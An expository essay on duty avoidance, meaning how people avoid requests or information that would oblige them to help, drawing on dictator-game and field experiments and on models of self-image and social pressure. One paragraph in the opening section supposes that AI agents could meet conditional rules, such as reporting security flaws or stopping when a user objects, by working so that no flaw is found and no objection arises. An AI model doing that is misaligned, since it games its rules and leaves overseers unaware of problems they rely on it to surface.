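# Avoiding situations that would create a duty to help

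## What it is to avoid a duty before it arises

A woman walking home sees a man begging at the next corner. She has change and knows she would give him some if he asked, so she takes a side street to avoid him. Her behaviour is hard to classify as generous or selfish, because she has refused nobody but has made sure that she will not help. For this reason, psychologists have run experiments on behaviour like hers since at least the 1970s, and economists later did too.

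Suppose that people who can spare a little ought to help someone who asks them directly. This is a conditional duty, which binds only if a certain condition holds, in this case that somebody asks. The event that makes a conditional duty binding is its trigger. Many ordinary duties have this form. A witness must testify once the court summons her, and a neighbour who learns that the old man next door has fallen must do something about it, though she had no such duty before she knew. Duty avoidance is acting to prevent a trigger in order not to come under the duty. Someone who takes a side street so that nobody can ask her for help is avoiding a duty in this sense, unlike someone who takes the same route because it is shorter.

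If the woman had walked on, heard the man's request and kept her change for no good reason, she would have broken the duty. If she had heard him but walked past because she honestly believed her pockets were empty, the duty would still have applied and she would have failed to fulfil it, but her mistake would excuse her from blame. Because she took the side street, nobody asked her for help, so she has no failure to excuse. She has not broken the rule "if someone asks, help", and she would not have broken it even if she had avoided such requests all her life.

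### Ways of keeping the trigger from occurring

One way to avoid a duty to help is to avoid learning of the need. For example, a man leaves a letter from his brother unopened, though nothing prevents him from reading it, because the brother usually writes when he is short of money. Researchers study this in the laboratory with the hidden-information game, in which a person choosing between two payments can look up how each one affects somebody else, but doesn't have to.

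Another way is to leave the situation or never enter it. The woman on the side street does this. So does a shopper who sees a charity collector at one entrance of a supermarket and uses the other, as happened in the field experiment reported in *Avoiding the Ask* (Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman, 2017). In the laboratory, researchers can add an exit option, which lets a person leave a giving situation, often at a small cost.

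People can also stay where they are and head off the request. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Gaertner, a caller whose accent suggested that he was African American telephoned white liberals and conservatives, claimed to have dialled a wrong number with his last dime, and asked them to ring a tow truck for him. Liberals who heard the request helped more often than conservatives did, but liberals were also more likely to hang up before he could make it. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) point out that hanging up early is also a way of refusing to find out whether the caller needs anything, so one act can prevent both the request and the knowledge of a need. Lin, Schaumberg and Reich, in *Sidestepping the rock and the hard place*, found that people avoid requests for help even in private and at a cost to themselves.

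In all these cases the person is able to help at the moment of avoiding, which distinguishes duty avoidance from disabling oneself. A man who leaves his wallet at home so that he has nothing to give has disabled himself, whereas a man who carries his wallet but takes a side street to avoid being asked can still give. Avoiders who fail to help therefore don't lack the means, so researchers can focus the experiments on motive.

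### The dictator game

In ordinary life it is hard to tell why people give, because a donor may want a tax deduction, a good reputation or a favour in return. The dictator game removes most of these rewards. An experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, a sum of money, often $10. The dictator decides how much of it, if any, to give to a second participant, the recipient, who must accept the decision. Neither knows who the other is, and they play once without swapping roles, so the recipient cannot repay a gift or punish a refusal. A dictator who cared only about her own earnings would keep all the money.

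In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. In the studies that Dana and colleagues review, dictators give away between 20 and 30 percent on average, and often a majority give something. Andreoni and colleagues recall that researchers had earlier explained apparent altruism as indirect selfishness, in which people help relatives or partners who will return the favour, or help because they fear sanctions for refusing. None of these explanations accounts for gifts to strangers in a single anonymous game, so the gifts looked like evidence that people care how others fare.

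Some economic models of giving assume that people dislike unequal outcomes. Others assume that people care about the total that everyone receives, or about whoever ends up with least. In all of these models, people's preferences are about how much each person is finally paid. Another proposal, the "warm glow", is that people find the act of giving itself rewarding, although Andreoni and colleagues regard warm glow as a placeholder for more specific motives that research still has to identify.

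Engel's 2011 meta-study, which pooled many dictator games, found no significant effect of letting the dictator take money from the recipient as well as give it. Zhang and Ortmann's 2014 re-analysis, which FORRT's *Dictator games* lists in an atlas of replications, confirmed Engel's other results but found that the option to take did make a significant difference. This was an early sign that the size of a gift depends on more than how much the dictator wants the recipient to have.

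### What the gifts leave open

Dana and colleagues tested the usual reading directly. At the end of an unrelated session, they gave forty Carnegie Mellon University students $10 each to divide with an anonymous recipient in steps of $1. They told the students that the recipient would then learn about the game, even if the gift was zero. Before passing anything on, the experimenters gave each student a second sheet with a new option, which was to take $9 instead of dividing the $10. The recipient would then get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. Students who took the $9 did not get to leave the room any sooner.

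If dictators cared only about how much money each person received, none would accept the $9. A selfish dictator would do better to keep $10, and one who placed any value on the recipient's money would do better to keep $9 and give $1. Yet 11 of the 40 accepted.

A second study repeated the game with 21 new dictators and added a private version with 24 others, in which the recipient never learned of the game. Any gift arrived with a note thanking the recipient for the day's participation, as though it were part of the ordinary pay.

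| | Dictators | First chose to give something | Of these, took the $9 | All who took the $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 40 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Second study, standard game | 21 | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Second study, private game | 24 | 13 | 0 | 1 |

Over the two standard games, 17 of the 43 people who had decided to give withdrew the gift once they could do so unnoticed. Their choices are inconsistent if they cared only about how the money was divided. A dictator who splits the $10 evenly prefers that to keeping $9 and giving $1. If she cares about the recipient at all, she also prefers keeping $9 and giving $1 to exiting, which leaves her with $9 and the recipient with nothing. She should therefore prefer the even split to the exit, yet people who had decided to give took the exit.

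If people who give when someone confronts them would also pay to avoid the confrontation, their giving does not simply show that they want the other person to be better off. They may have wanted to meet an expectation or avoid looking mean, and would have been happier without the expectation. *Giving Versus Giving In* (2014) uses "giving" for help that people offer willingly and "giving in" for help that they offer reluctantly, often under social pressure or from a sense of obligation.

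The opinion of an anonymous stranger can matter a great deal to people. Dana and colleagues borrow the philosopher Jon Elster's example that most people would not pick their noses in view of a passing train, even though the passengers will never see them again. In the standard game, the recipient does not know who the dictator is but does know that somebody had $10 to divide. If the dictator takes the exit, the recipient does not learn even that.

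The results of the private game link the exits to the recipient's knowledge. People might leave a dictator game because they dislike the responsibility, because they prefer having no choice to make, or because they assume that an experimenter who offers an option wants them to use it. These motives would also apply in the private game, yet only 1 dictator in 24 left it, compared with 9 in 21 in the standard game. The groups were small, but the difference is too large to put down easily to chance. The gifts are weaker evidence, because the difference between the average gift in the private game ($1.79) and in the standard game ($2.67) was not statistically significant.

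Dana and colleagues also sketch a model of the motive, which they adapt from work by Battigalli and Dufwenberg on tipping taxi drivers. The dictator's satisfaction is

U = X − m − a × |e − m|

where X is the sum she starts with, m is her gift, e is the gift that she thinks the recipient expects, and a is her sensitivity to falling short of that expectation. Take X = 10 and e = 5. Giving $5 yields 5, and giving nothing yields 10 − 5a, so she gives only if a is greater than 1. Taking the exit lowers the expectation to zero and yields 9. That is better than keeping everything whenever a is greater than 0.2. The model thus accounts for a puzzling minority, the dictators who had given nothing and still paid $1 to leave: they care about the expectation, though not $5 worth.

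By the same arithmetic, the model implies that anyone who gives more than $1 should prefer the exit. But 26 of the 43 givers in the experiments stayed, and 13 of 24 people gave something in the private game, where there was no expectation to meet. Some of them may have wanted to look decent to the experimenters or to themselves. The results also fit with many people simply wanting the recipient to have some money, and Dana and colleagues accept that such people exist. Their result undermines the inference from giving to caring, but it leaves open how many givers do care.

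Keeping everything is ambiguous as well. In interviews afterwards, some participants said that one ought to keep the whole $10 and that others expected it. A dictator who thinks this may be following what she takes to be the rule, so her giving nothing would be weak evidence of how much she cares about fairness.

Avoidance also does not show that a person is callous. Andreoni and colleagues compare the avoider to someone who loves chocolate cake and keeps away from the bakery. She knows that a request will stir her sympathy, that she will then either give or feel guilty, and that she cannot give every time, so she limits how often she is asked. They argue that a purely selfish person gains nothing by avoiding a request, since he can refuse without guilt. On this view, some of the people who avoid requests are among the most soft-hearted. Avoidance is therefore no more reliable as evidence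 of indifference than giving is as evidence of care.

### Rival explanations

Four accounts of duty avoidance compete in what follows, and they differ over what the avoider is after.

- **Excuse:** people want to act selfishly and still appear decent, to others or to themselves, and not knowing lets them do both.
- **Pressure:** a request, or the knowledge that someone expects help, is unpleasant to face, and people avoid it as they would avoid any other discomfort.
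- **Norm:** people follow a rule that really does bind only those who know of a need or whom somebody asks, and they see no fault in staying outside its reach.
- **Inattention:** many apparent avoiders are not avoiding anything, because they never thought to look, or did not care enough to spend the effort.

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006) is the classic statement of the excuse account. It found significantly less generosity when participants could leave the link between their choices and the results uncertain, and concluded that many people who behave fairly when that link is plain do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair. The accounts can be true of different people, or of one person on different days. But they predict different things, for instance about whether someone will still avoid a request when nobody could find out, or will look at the facts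 when looking takes no effort.

Two further questions do not depend entirely on which account is correct. The first is whether duty avoidance is wrong. The woman on the side street broke no rule about answering requests, but many people would think less of her if they knew why she turned. This suggests either that she had some other duty or that arranging one's life to avoid a duty can itself be a fault. The second is whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could learn the same behaviour. Developers often give them conditional rules, such as reporting a security flaw if they find one or stopping if the user objects. An agent can satisfy these rules by responding properly when it finds a flaw or the user objects, or by working in such a way that it never finds a flaw and the user never objects.

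## The view that people avoid knowing in order to have an excuse

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* concluded that many people share money mainly because they dislike appearing unfair. If so, we would expect them to stop sharing once they can take the larger amount without clearly appearing selfish. Dana, Weber and Kuang called whatever makes this possible "moral wiggle room". A person who does not know how her choice affects others has a good deal of it. She also has no duty that applies only to people who know of a need.

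### One plain choice and three blurred ones

Dana, Weber and Kuang began with a dictator game with two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B paid them $5 each. Both players knew this, so a dictator who chose A knew that gaining a dollar would cost the recipient four. In this baseline, 26 percent of dictators chose A, as Grossman and van der Weele report in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (2013).

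In the hidden-information treatment, which most later research has copied, the dictator still earned $6 from A and $5 from B but did not know what the recipient would earn. There were two equally likely possibilities:

| | A pays dictator / recipient | B pays dictator / recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Their interests conflict | $6 / $1 | $5 / $5 |
| Their interests agree | $6 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

The dictator could click a button to find out which possibility was real. The click was free, and the recipient never learned whether the dictator had clicked. Even so, 44 percent chose without looking. Some who looked found a conflict and took A anyway. These two groups together made up 53 percent, twice the share who had taken A in the baseline. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found a similar rate of ignorance, 45 percent, across 14 studies.

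The other treatments showed the payoffs but made something else unclear. Under plausible deniability, either the dictator or the computer might make the choice, and the recipient could not tell which had. A recipient who got $1 therefore could not conclude that anyone had been mean to him. The dictator still knew exactly what the recipient would get if she chose A, so this treatment mainly helped her avoid blame from him.

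In the multiple-dictators treatment, two dictators chose at the same time, and the recipient got the worse payment only if both chose A. One dictator's choice therefore mattered only when the other chose A, and it then decided whether the recipient got $1 or $5, as in the baseline. Someone who gives up a dollar for the recipient's sake in the baseline should do so here too. *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, illustrates the logic with ice cream. Suppose people think chocolate sinful and vanilla nice. If Bob and Alice each pick vanilla when they choose alone, but pick chocolate when they get it only if both ask for it, they probably wanted chocolate all along and chose vanilla to avoid disapproval.

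Generosity fell in these treatments as well, but the multiple-dictators result gives the excuse account the least support. A recipient who gets $1 knows that both dictators chose A, so their intentions are not in doubt. Each dictator may have felt less responsible for an outcome they produced together. Darley and Latané studied this effect in 1968 among bystanders to emergencies.

Dana, Weber and Kuang also explained in more than one way why wiggle room matters. In some passages they wrote that it gives people an excuse or justification for not giving, and in others that people no longer feel compelled to give or that the norm of fairness seems less binding. These are different claims. If fairness really seems less binding to someone who does not know the payoffs, she has nothing to excuse, and the norm account describes her better. Later defenders of the excuse account have made it more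 precise, mostly by developing the idea that people want to think well of themselves.

### Why a person who would share ought to look

The 44 percent figure is surprising because looking is free and would help anyone who wants to treat the recipient fairly. To see how much it would help, suppose that a dictator's satisfaction equals her own money plus *a* times the recipient's.

If their interests conflict, A gives her 6 + a and B gives her 5 + 5a, so she prefers B when a is above 1/4. If their interests agree, A is better for both of them, and she takes it whatever a is.

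Now suppose she does not look. A brings the recipient either $1 or $5, and B brings him the other amount, so each brings him $3 on average. B is no better for him on average, so she has no reason to give up a dollar to choose it, however much she cares about him. She takes A, which is worth 6 + 3a to her.

If she looks and a is above 1/4, she takes B when there is a conflict and A when there is none. On average this is worth

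½(5 + 5a) + ½(6 + 5a) = 5.5 + 5a

and the gain from looking is

(5.5 + 5a) − (6 + 3a) = (4a − 1)/2.

Looking is worth 50 cents to someone who values the recipient's money half as much as her own, and $1.50 to someone who values it equally. Someone who values it less than a quarter as much takes A whatever she finds, so looking is worth nothing to her and she may or may not look.

The people with nothing to gain by looking are therefore those who would take A in the baseline, as 26 percent of dictators did. If people cared only about who ends up with how much, no more than about 26 percent should have stayed ignorant, and fewer if some selfish people looked out of curiosity. Instead, 44 percent stayed ignorant, and this gap is the main evidence for the excuse account. In a replication by Larson and Capra, the figures were 22 and 53 percent. Exley and Kessler (2023) note that researchers have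 found such a gap many times, and that a leading explanation is that people want to see themselves as less selfish.

The conclusion does not depend on the simple weight a. If a person cares only about results, free information cannot leave her worse off, whatever she wants for herself and the recipient, because she can look and still make the choice she would have made without it. So a person who would share if she knew, but decides not to find out, must care about something besides the payments.

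However, she may not have decided anything. The gain from looking is zero at a = 1/4 and grows slowly from there, so someone with a = 0.3 gains only 10 cents by clicking. A little laziness could keep such people from looking, and we can't tell from the calculation how many of them there are.

### How chosen ignorance can still excuse

An obvious objection to the excuse account is that a person who chose not to know is aware of that choice, so it is unclear why her ignorance should make her feel any better. Yet people do appeal to such ignorance. Executives at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, argued at trial that they had not known of any fraud, although they had told the company's lawyers not to look into its accounts. Albert Speer, a minister in Hitler's government, later wrote that he had asked nobody about the extermination camps because he "did not want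 to know what was happening there".

Grossman and van der Weele, who discuss both cases, built a model to answer the objection. A person in the model can take a costly action that may benefit someone else, and before deciding she can find out whether it would. Her satisfaction is

U = x(θW − c) − kI + μE

Here x is 1 if she takes the helpful action and 0 otherwise, c is what she gives up by taking it, and W is the benefit to the other person, which is either a positive amount w or zero. Her type, θ, is how much she cares about that benefit, and it plays the same role as a in the calculation above. I is 1 if she looks and 0 otherwise, and k is what she gives up by looking. E is her image, the estimate of θ that an observer would form after seeing what she knew and did, and μ is how much she cares about that estimate.

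In the experiments no other person sees whether the dictator looked, so the observer has to be the dictator herself. This assumes that people lack full access to their own motives and learn what they are like partly from what they do, an idea that goes back to Bodner and Prelec (2003). Choosing with this in mind is called self-signalling. Grossman and van der Weele compare the observer to the imagined spectator in Adam Smith's moral theory and to Freud's super-ego.

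Some people in the model are purely selfish and do not care about their image, so θ and μ are zero for them. Everyone else cares about image and has a θ between 0 and 1. The model assumes that image alone never makes helping worthwhile. The observer uses Bayes' rule, so a person's image is the average θ of everyone who would have known what she knew and done what she did.

As an illustration, in a made-up population that plays the dictator games above, three of every ten people are selfish (θ = 0), four care a little (θ = 0.2) and three care more (θ = 0.35). For the seven who are not selfish, satisfaction is the sum of their own dollars, θ times the recipient's dollars, and their image.

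In the baseline, someone who cares a little would take A if she did not care about her image, because 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.20 is more than 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.00. But if only selfish people take A, taking it gives her an image of zero, and sharing gives her an image equal to the average θ of the seven people who share, about 0.26. Sharing is then worth 6.26 to her and A is worth 6.20, so she shares, and only the three selfish people take A.

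In the hidden-information game, suppose that the selfish people look out of curiosity and that those who care more look because they want to use what they find. Someone who cares a little then faces these totals:

| What she does | Own money | 0.2 × recipient's money | Image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look, takes A | 6.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 6.80 |
| Looks, finds no conflict, takes A | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 7.18 |
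| Looks, finds a conflict, takes B | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 6.35 |
| Looks, finds a conflict, takes A | 6.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 6.20 |

If she found a conflict, she would share, because sharing would be worth 6.35 to her and not sharing 6.20. Conflict and no conflict are equally likely, so looking is worth about 6.76 to her on average. Not looking is worth 6.80, so she does not look.

A person who doesn't look appears less caring than people who look and share, but she isn't grouped with those who look, see that they will hurt someone and go ahead, all of whom are selfish. She avoids the information because she expects it would lead her to give up money, so she can truthfully tell herself that she would have shared if she had known. Grossman and van der Weele's published paper, *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), makes a similar point, that ignorance lets a person keep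 believing she would have acted well with full information.

In the made-up population, 40 percent of people do not look, although only 30 percent take A in the baseline. Half of the selfish people who look find a conflict and take A, so 55 percent in total act unlike someone who wants the fair outcome. These figures are close to the experimental ones, but the match is not evidence for the model, because the example starts from numbers that produce it.

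The example also shows that not looking preserves a fairly good image only because the selfish people look. If they stayed ignorant too, the average θ of those who do not look would fall to about 0.11, and someone who cares a little would do better to look. When Grossman and van der Weele show that hiding information can make people more selfish overall, they likewise assume that the population contains enough selfish people and that enough of them look even though the information is useless to them. They defend this with other experiments in which people paid for information that did not serve their interests.

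Grossman and van der Weele point out that their model also has a stable outcome in which people regard chosen ignorance as worse than open selfishness. In that outcome, nobody who cares about their image stays ignorant when it is easy to find out, so the model does not imply that anyone will avoid information. It shows that chosen ignorance can work as an excuse, but we need evidence about how people judge it to know whether it does.

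### Tests of the self-image explanation

In one of Grossman and van der Weele's experiments, recipients rated how "social" a dictator would be, on a five-point scale, for each combination of looking or not looking and choosing A or B. They rated a dictator who chose A without looking as more social than one who looked, found a conflict and chose A. They rated a dictator who chose B without looking as less social than one who chose B knowing there was a conflict. Experiments in which the injured party can reject an unequal offer have had similar results.

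The most distinctive test of this view compares looking before a choice with looking after it. Once a person has made her choice, ignorance cannot protect her image, because she has already shown what she would do. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, Grossman and van der Weele ran the standard hidden-information game alongside a version in which dictators stated what they would choose in each of the two possible situations and could then click to learn which was real. When looking came before the choice, 54 percent did not look, compared with 26 percent when it came after. If people cared only about results, more of them would look before choosing, when the information is useful, than afterwards, when it is not.

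Most people therefore wanted to know, as long as knowing could no longer cost them anything. Fifteen of the dictators who chose in advance had decided to share only if there was a conflict. They would have learned which situation was real from their own pay at the end of the session, yet 73 percent of them still clicked to find out.

The same experiment repeated the original comparison, with a similar result. In the baseline, 9 of 26 dictators (35 percent) took A. In the standard hidden-information game, 23 of 39 (59 percent) either did not look or took A knowing there was a conflict. The difference is barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.047), but it is more convincing as one of many replications.

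One result fits the model less well. Of the dictators who had to state a choice for each situation, 54 percent said they would take A in a conflict. They could not use ignorance as an excuse, so under the model we would expect them to behave much like the dictators in the baseline, of whom 35 percent took A. If anything, they should have been more generous, because stating a willingness to share always improves their self-image but costs them money only half the time. The difference between 54 and 35 percent was not statistically significant in groups this small, but it raises the possibility that the hidden-information game makes people less generous in some way that has little to do with avoiding information.

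Another experiment, at Goethe University Frankfurt, tested whether people would pay not to know. The dictator earned €10 from A and €6 from B, and the recipient earned €1 or €6. Dictators had to click one button to look or another to remain ignorant, so nobody could stay ignorant by doing nothing. In one version looking was free, in another looking cost €0.50, and in a third remaining ignorant cost €0.50.

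Charging for information more than doubled the share who stayed ignorant, and charging for ignorance cut it by more than half, as any theory would predict. But a theory in which people care only about final payments cannot explain why 12 percent of dictators gave up 50 cents to stay ignorant. A selfish dictator would take the free information and keep the 50 cents, and a generous one would want to know. The evidence is thin because the group was small. Grossman and van der Weele calculate that the true share could be anywhere from 4 to 28 percent, and a few confused participants could produce a figure at the low end. However, they report that Cain and Dana independently found that a minority of people will pay for ignorance.

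The participants' own explanations give some support to the excuse account. Of the eleven dictators in Frankfurt who stayed ignorant when looking was free, three said they wanted to avoid a bad conscience and two said they wanted to avoid having to be nice. Three other dictators looked, took A in a conflict and then falsely reported in the questionnaire that they had not known. Since they lied to the experimenter, they must have cared what others thought of them, so self-image is not the only motive. Avoiding information probably does not depend on the experimenter, though, because Grossman and Hua report that people also do it in double-blind experiments, in which not even the experimenters know who chose what.

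The excuse account also fits how consumers behave. In experiments by Ehrich and Irwin, people were reluctant to ask whether a product had been made ethically, but they used the information when it was given to them. If they had not cared how the product was made, the information would have made no difference.

Other results are harder to explain. Both the model and the calculation of what looking is worth imply that people should avoid information less when the other person stands to gain more, because more of them would then rather know and help. But van der Weele (2013) found in *Inconvenient Truths* that the size of the recipient's possible benefit had little effect on whether people looked. The cost of the fair choice to the chooser seems to matter more, since Grossman and Hua report that people are less likely to avoid information when that cost is lower. This suggests that people think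 more about what they might lose by knowing than about how much good they could do with the knowledge.

Guilt could also produce much of this behaviour, even in people who don't care what their actions reveal about them. Suppose someone feels less than half as guilty about a 50 percent chance of harming another person as she does about certainly harming him. If she wants to take A in any case, not looking reduces the guilt she can expect to feel. Grossman and van der Weele accept that emotions of this kind may play a role, but they prefer their own model partly because it explains why choosing ignorance should feel so much better than knowingly causing harm, whereas the guilt explanation has to assume this.

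### Risk as another excuse

If people who avoid information are looking for an excuse, they should use other excuses too when they are available. Exley (2015) tested this with risk in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*. People often give less when their donation is more likely to do little good. That could be reasonable, since a gift that may be wasted is worth less than one that will certainly help. But the risk may also give people an excuse to keep money they would have kept anyway.

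To separate these explanations, Exley had laboratory participants evaluate risky payments to themselves and risky payments to a charity. Some decisions involved no trade-off between the participant's money and the charity's, so they showed how much participants disliked each kind of risk when nothing tempted them to exaggerate. In other decisions, participants had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, so a strong dislike of the charity's risk would also leave them with more money.

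When participants did not have to trade off money for themselves against money for a charity, they responded to the two kinds of risk in much the same way. When they did, they became more averse to risks borne by the charity and less averse to risks they bore themselves. Both changes favoured keeping the money. A genuine dislike of risk cannot explain this, because the risks were the same with and without the trade-off.

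These participants knew the chances and could have calculated what a donation would achieve, so the finding does not depend on anyone failing to look something up. It supports the broader claim that people adjust how they weigh a consideration when doing so lets them keep money with a clearer conscience. As further evidence, Grossman and Hua cite Exley and Kessler's 2024 study *Motivated Errors*, which found that people make mistakes that serve their own interests when decisions are confusing.

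Ignorance can prevent a conditional duty from arising, whereas risk can only provide a reason not to fulfil one. A person who refuses to donate because the charity might waste the money has already been asked, and her excuse is about whether she should give. A person who does not look may never learn that anybody needs help.

### What only the excuse account predicts

Much of this evidence fits more than one explanation. People who look only after committing themselves may be protecting their self-image, but the norm account would also explain the timing if they believe that a duty to share binds only those who know before they choose. Inattention may also contribute, because some dictators might have skipped the button without noticing what it was for, while those who had to state a choice for each situation had to think about the recipient's payoffs.

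If the norm account is right, someone who sincerely thinks that she owes nothing until she knows has no reason to hide that she did not look, or to mind if others notice. The excuse account implies that people should avoid information less when their avoidance becomes more obvious, as when they must actively choose ignorance on a screen instead of simply leaving a button alone. Grossman and Hua report that ignorance does fall in that case. This result does not rule out inattention, which would also decrease if people had to make an active choice. The dictators in Frankfurt who falsely claimed ignorance are better evidence against the norm account, although there were only three of them.

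If people want an excuse and ignorance is just one way to get it, they should avoid information less when they have another excuse. In a hidden-information game, for example, dictators could be told that any money for the recipient might not arrive. They could then look at the recipient's payoffs, find that these conflict with their own, and still keep the larger payment on the grounds that sharing might do no good. If the excuse account is right, more of them should look than in the ordinary game. The inattention and norm accounts give no reason to expect this.

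The self-signalling model's most peculiar prediction is that a very small fee for looking can reduce ignorance. On most accounts, a fee can only increase ignorance or leave it unchanged. In this model, selfish people who had looked out of curiosity would stop, because the information is not worth even a cent to them. With more selfish people among those who do not look, ignorance would become a worse sign about a person's character. In the made-up population, a one-cent fee would therefore lead the people who care a little to start looking, and the number who remain ignorant would fall from four in ten to three. Grossman and van der Weele note that their model allows for this reversal, but their own fee of €0.50 greatly increased ignorance. A test would need a much smaller fee, and if ignorance fell, neither laziness nor a narrow sense of duty could easily explain it.

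## The view that people avoid being asked because asking creates pressure

On the pressure account, people avoid being asked for help because they expect the encounter to be worse than the detour. For example, a woman might take a side street to avoid a man on the corner who wants money. If he asks her, she must either give him money that she would rather keep or refuse him to his face, and she would find both unpleasant. She already knows that he wants money, so she can't be taking the side street to stay ignorant of it. People who avoid requests for this reason don't need to deceive themselves about what they are doing.

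If this view is right, many people who give when asked would prefer not to be asked. We would also expect more people to avoid a request when it is hard to ignore, and fewer to avoid it when doing so takes more effort.

### Paying to leave a giving situation

In the exit experiment by Dana and colleagues, about a third of the dictators in the standard game paid a dollar to leave, but almost nobody did in the private game, where the recipient would not learn about the game either way. The dictators had decided how to divide the money before they heard of the exit, so they were not paying to escape a difficult choice. The size of the gift they had planned also made little difference to whether they left. They paid only to keep the recipient from learning about the game.

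A single price shows how many people would pay a dollar to leave, but not how much leaving is worth to them. In *Is generosity involuntary?*, Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2007) asked each dictator to name the smallest sum for which she would leave the game. Following a standard procedure, the experimenter then drew a price at random. If the price was at least as high as the sum she had named, she took it and left. Otherwise she played. Her answer affected whether she left but not what she got for leaving, so she gained nothing by misstating it.

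On average, dictators were willing to leave the game for 82 percent of the money they had to divide. Someone who cares only about money, her own or the recipient's, should never accept less than 100 percent, because by staying she could keep everything. Yet 64 percent of participants would accept less. They were apparently willing to lose money to avoid playing, though some may have misunderstood the procedure, which is more complicated than a choice between $9 and $10.

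Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006), in *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences*, varied the price of leaving a dictator game to see who would leave. They distinguished three types of people. Willing sharers give, and would choose to be in a situation where they can. Reluctant sharers give if they are in the game but would rather be out of it. Non-sharers never give. An ordinary dictator game cannot separate willing from reluctant sharers, because both give money.

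When players in the dictator game could opt out at no cost, the number who shared fell by half. Some of the most generous players stopped sharing, so a large gift in the ordinary game did not show that the giver was glad to make it. Knutsson, Martinsson and Wollbrant (2012) report in *Do people avoid opportunities to donate?* that 33 to 41 percent of dictators opted out in Lazear and colleagues' experiments.

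In another of their experiments, the recipient first decided whether to share $2 with the dictator, without knowing that the dictator would later have $10 to divide. Dictators gave more to recipients who had shared, even when the dictators could leave the game. But the option to leave reduced giving by about as much as it had in the ordinary game, so gratitude had not made reluctant sharers willing. Recipients who had kept the whole $2 got almost nothing, and some dictators stayed in the game and gave them nothing. We would expect this on the pressure account, since a dictator who feels she owes the recipient nothing has no pressure to escape.

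Lazear and colleagues also paid people to enter the game, and the effect of doing so can be worked out. Suppose that a reluctant sharer gets no satisfaction from giving but, once in the game, gives away a fraction *a* of whatever she has. If she can take w′ dollars and stay out, or enter with w dollars, she will enter only if

(1 − a) × w > w′

If staying out of the game pays $10, someone who would give 10 percent enters when the amount to divide is above $11.11, while someone who would give 40 percent needs more than $16.67. A small subsidy should therefore attract non-sharers and the least generous of the reluctant sharers, and it did. The total amount shared rose, but the average gift among those who entered fell. When the same participants faced larger and larger subsidies, the reluctant sharers who had given most in the ordinary game were the last to return. When entering cost money,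 few people entered, and those who did shared much more on average.

Reluctant people who give the most under pressure gain the most by avoiding requests, so an organisation that makes requests easy to avoid will lose some of its largest donors along with its smallest.

### At the doors of a supermarket

Andreoni and colleagues offered a similar choice to shoppers who did not know they were in an experiment. In December 2009 they worked with the Salvation Army, a charity whose volunteers ring bells beside red kettles outside American shops before Christmas to collect donations. The experiment took place at a store in a suburb of Boston with two main entrances, both visible from the car park.

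A woman with a bell always stood at door 1. Half of the time, another stood at door 2. In some periods the ringers only rang their bells and avoided eye contact. In others they tried to catch each shopper's eye and said, "Hi, how are you? Merry Christmas. Please give today." These words contained no information about the charity, so any effect must have come from the asking.

The four combinations were tested in 16 blocks of 92 minutes over four weekdays, with each combination occurring once a day and once in each time slot. Assistants in parked cars counted 17,662 entries and exits through the two doors, so a shopper who entered and left through them was counted twice. The figures for giving in the table are adjusted for the day and the time of day.

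| Ringers | Passings at door 1 | Passings at door 2 | Givers per 23 minutes | Donations per 92 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, door 1 only | 2,563 | 2,284 | 7.4 | $30 |
| Silent, both doors | 2,508 | 2,174 | 12.4 | $63 |
| Spoken request, door 1 only | 1,728 | 2,321 | 11.5 | $51 |
| Spoken request, both doors | 1,918 | 2,166 | 19.0 | $91 |

With a ringer at door 1 only, traffic through that door fell from 2,563 passings when she was silent to 1,728 when she spoke, a drop of 32.6 percent. When ringers spoke at both doors, traffic at door 1 fell by 25.2 percent. A silent ringer at door 2 made no significant difference to the traffic there.

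The request drove some people away but persuaded others to give. With one ringer, it raised the number of givers by 55 percent and donations by 69 percent. When the ringer at door 1 stayed silent, she received about 119 gifts from 2,563 passings, or fewer than 5 per hundred. When she asked, she received about 184 gifts from 1,728 passings, or nearly 11 per hundred. Asking therefore brought in about 65 more gifts but reduced traffic by 835 passings, or roughly 13 for every extra gift.

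Andreoni and colleagues describe the decision from the point of view of a shopper getting out of her car. Let uₛ be how satisfied she expects to be if she passes the ringer and reacts as she usually would. Let u₀ be how satisfied she expects to be if she uses another door and gives nothing, and let c be the trouble of the detour. She avoids the ringer if

u₀ − c > uₛ

and goes out of her way to find one if uₛ − c > u₀. In all other cases she uses the nearest door. She may want to avoid the ringer because she expects to give more than she thinks sensible, or because she expects to refuse and feel guilty.

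To estimate how many people looked for a ringer, Andreoni and colleagues compared one ringer with two. Since the doors carry about equal traffic, a second ringer should double the number of givers if nobody changed doors because of the ringers, and add none if every giver went looking for one. A second speaking ringer raised the number of givers by 65 percent and donations by 80 percent. Most givers gave at whichever door was convenient, and a small minority probably went looking for a ringer.

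Andreoni and colleagues think most avoiders wanted to avoid saying no and would not have given if the ringer had reached them. More people avoided door 1 when it alone had a speaking ringer than when both doors had one, yet slightly, but not significantly, more people gave there. This suggests that few of the extra avoiders would otherwise have given.

The inference is weaker than it looks. Andreoni and colleagues concede that they cannot distinguish people who avoided giving from people who sought out a ringer, and gifts from seekers at door 1 could have offset the gifts that avoiders withheld. The comparison also mainly concerns shoppers who switched from door 1 to door 2, but most of the missing shoppers must have gone elsewhere, because door 1 lost 835 passings and door 2 gained only 37.

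They had apparently gone to a third door, around the corner from door 1, that led to a recycling area. The researchers learned only after the experiment that shoppers could enter the store through that door. No ringer ever stood there, so the experiment did not show what these shoppers would have done if they could not avoid the request.

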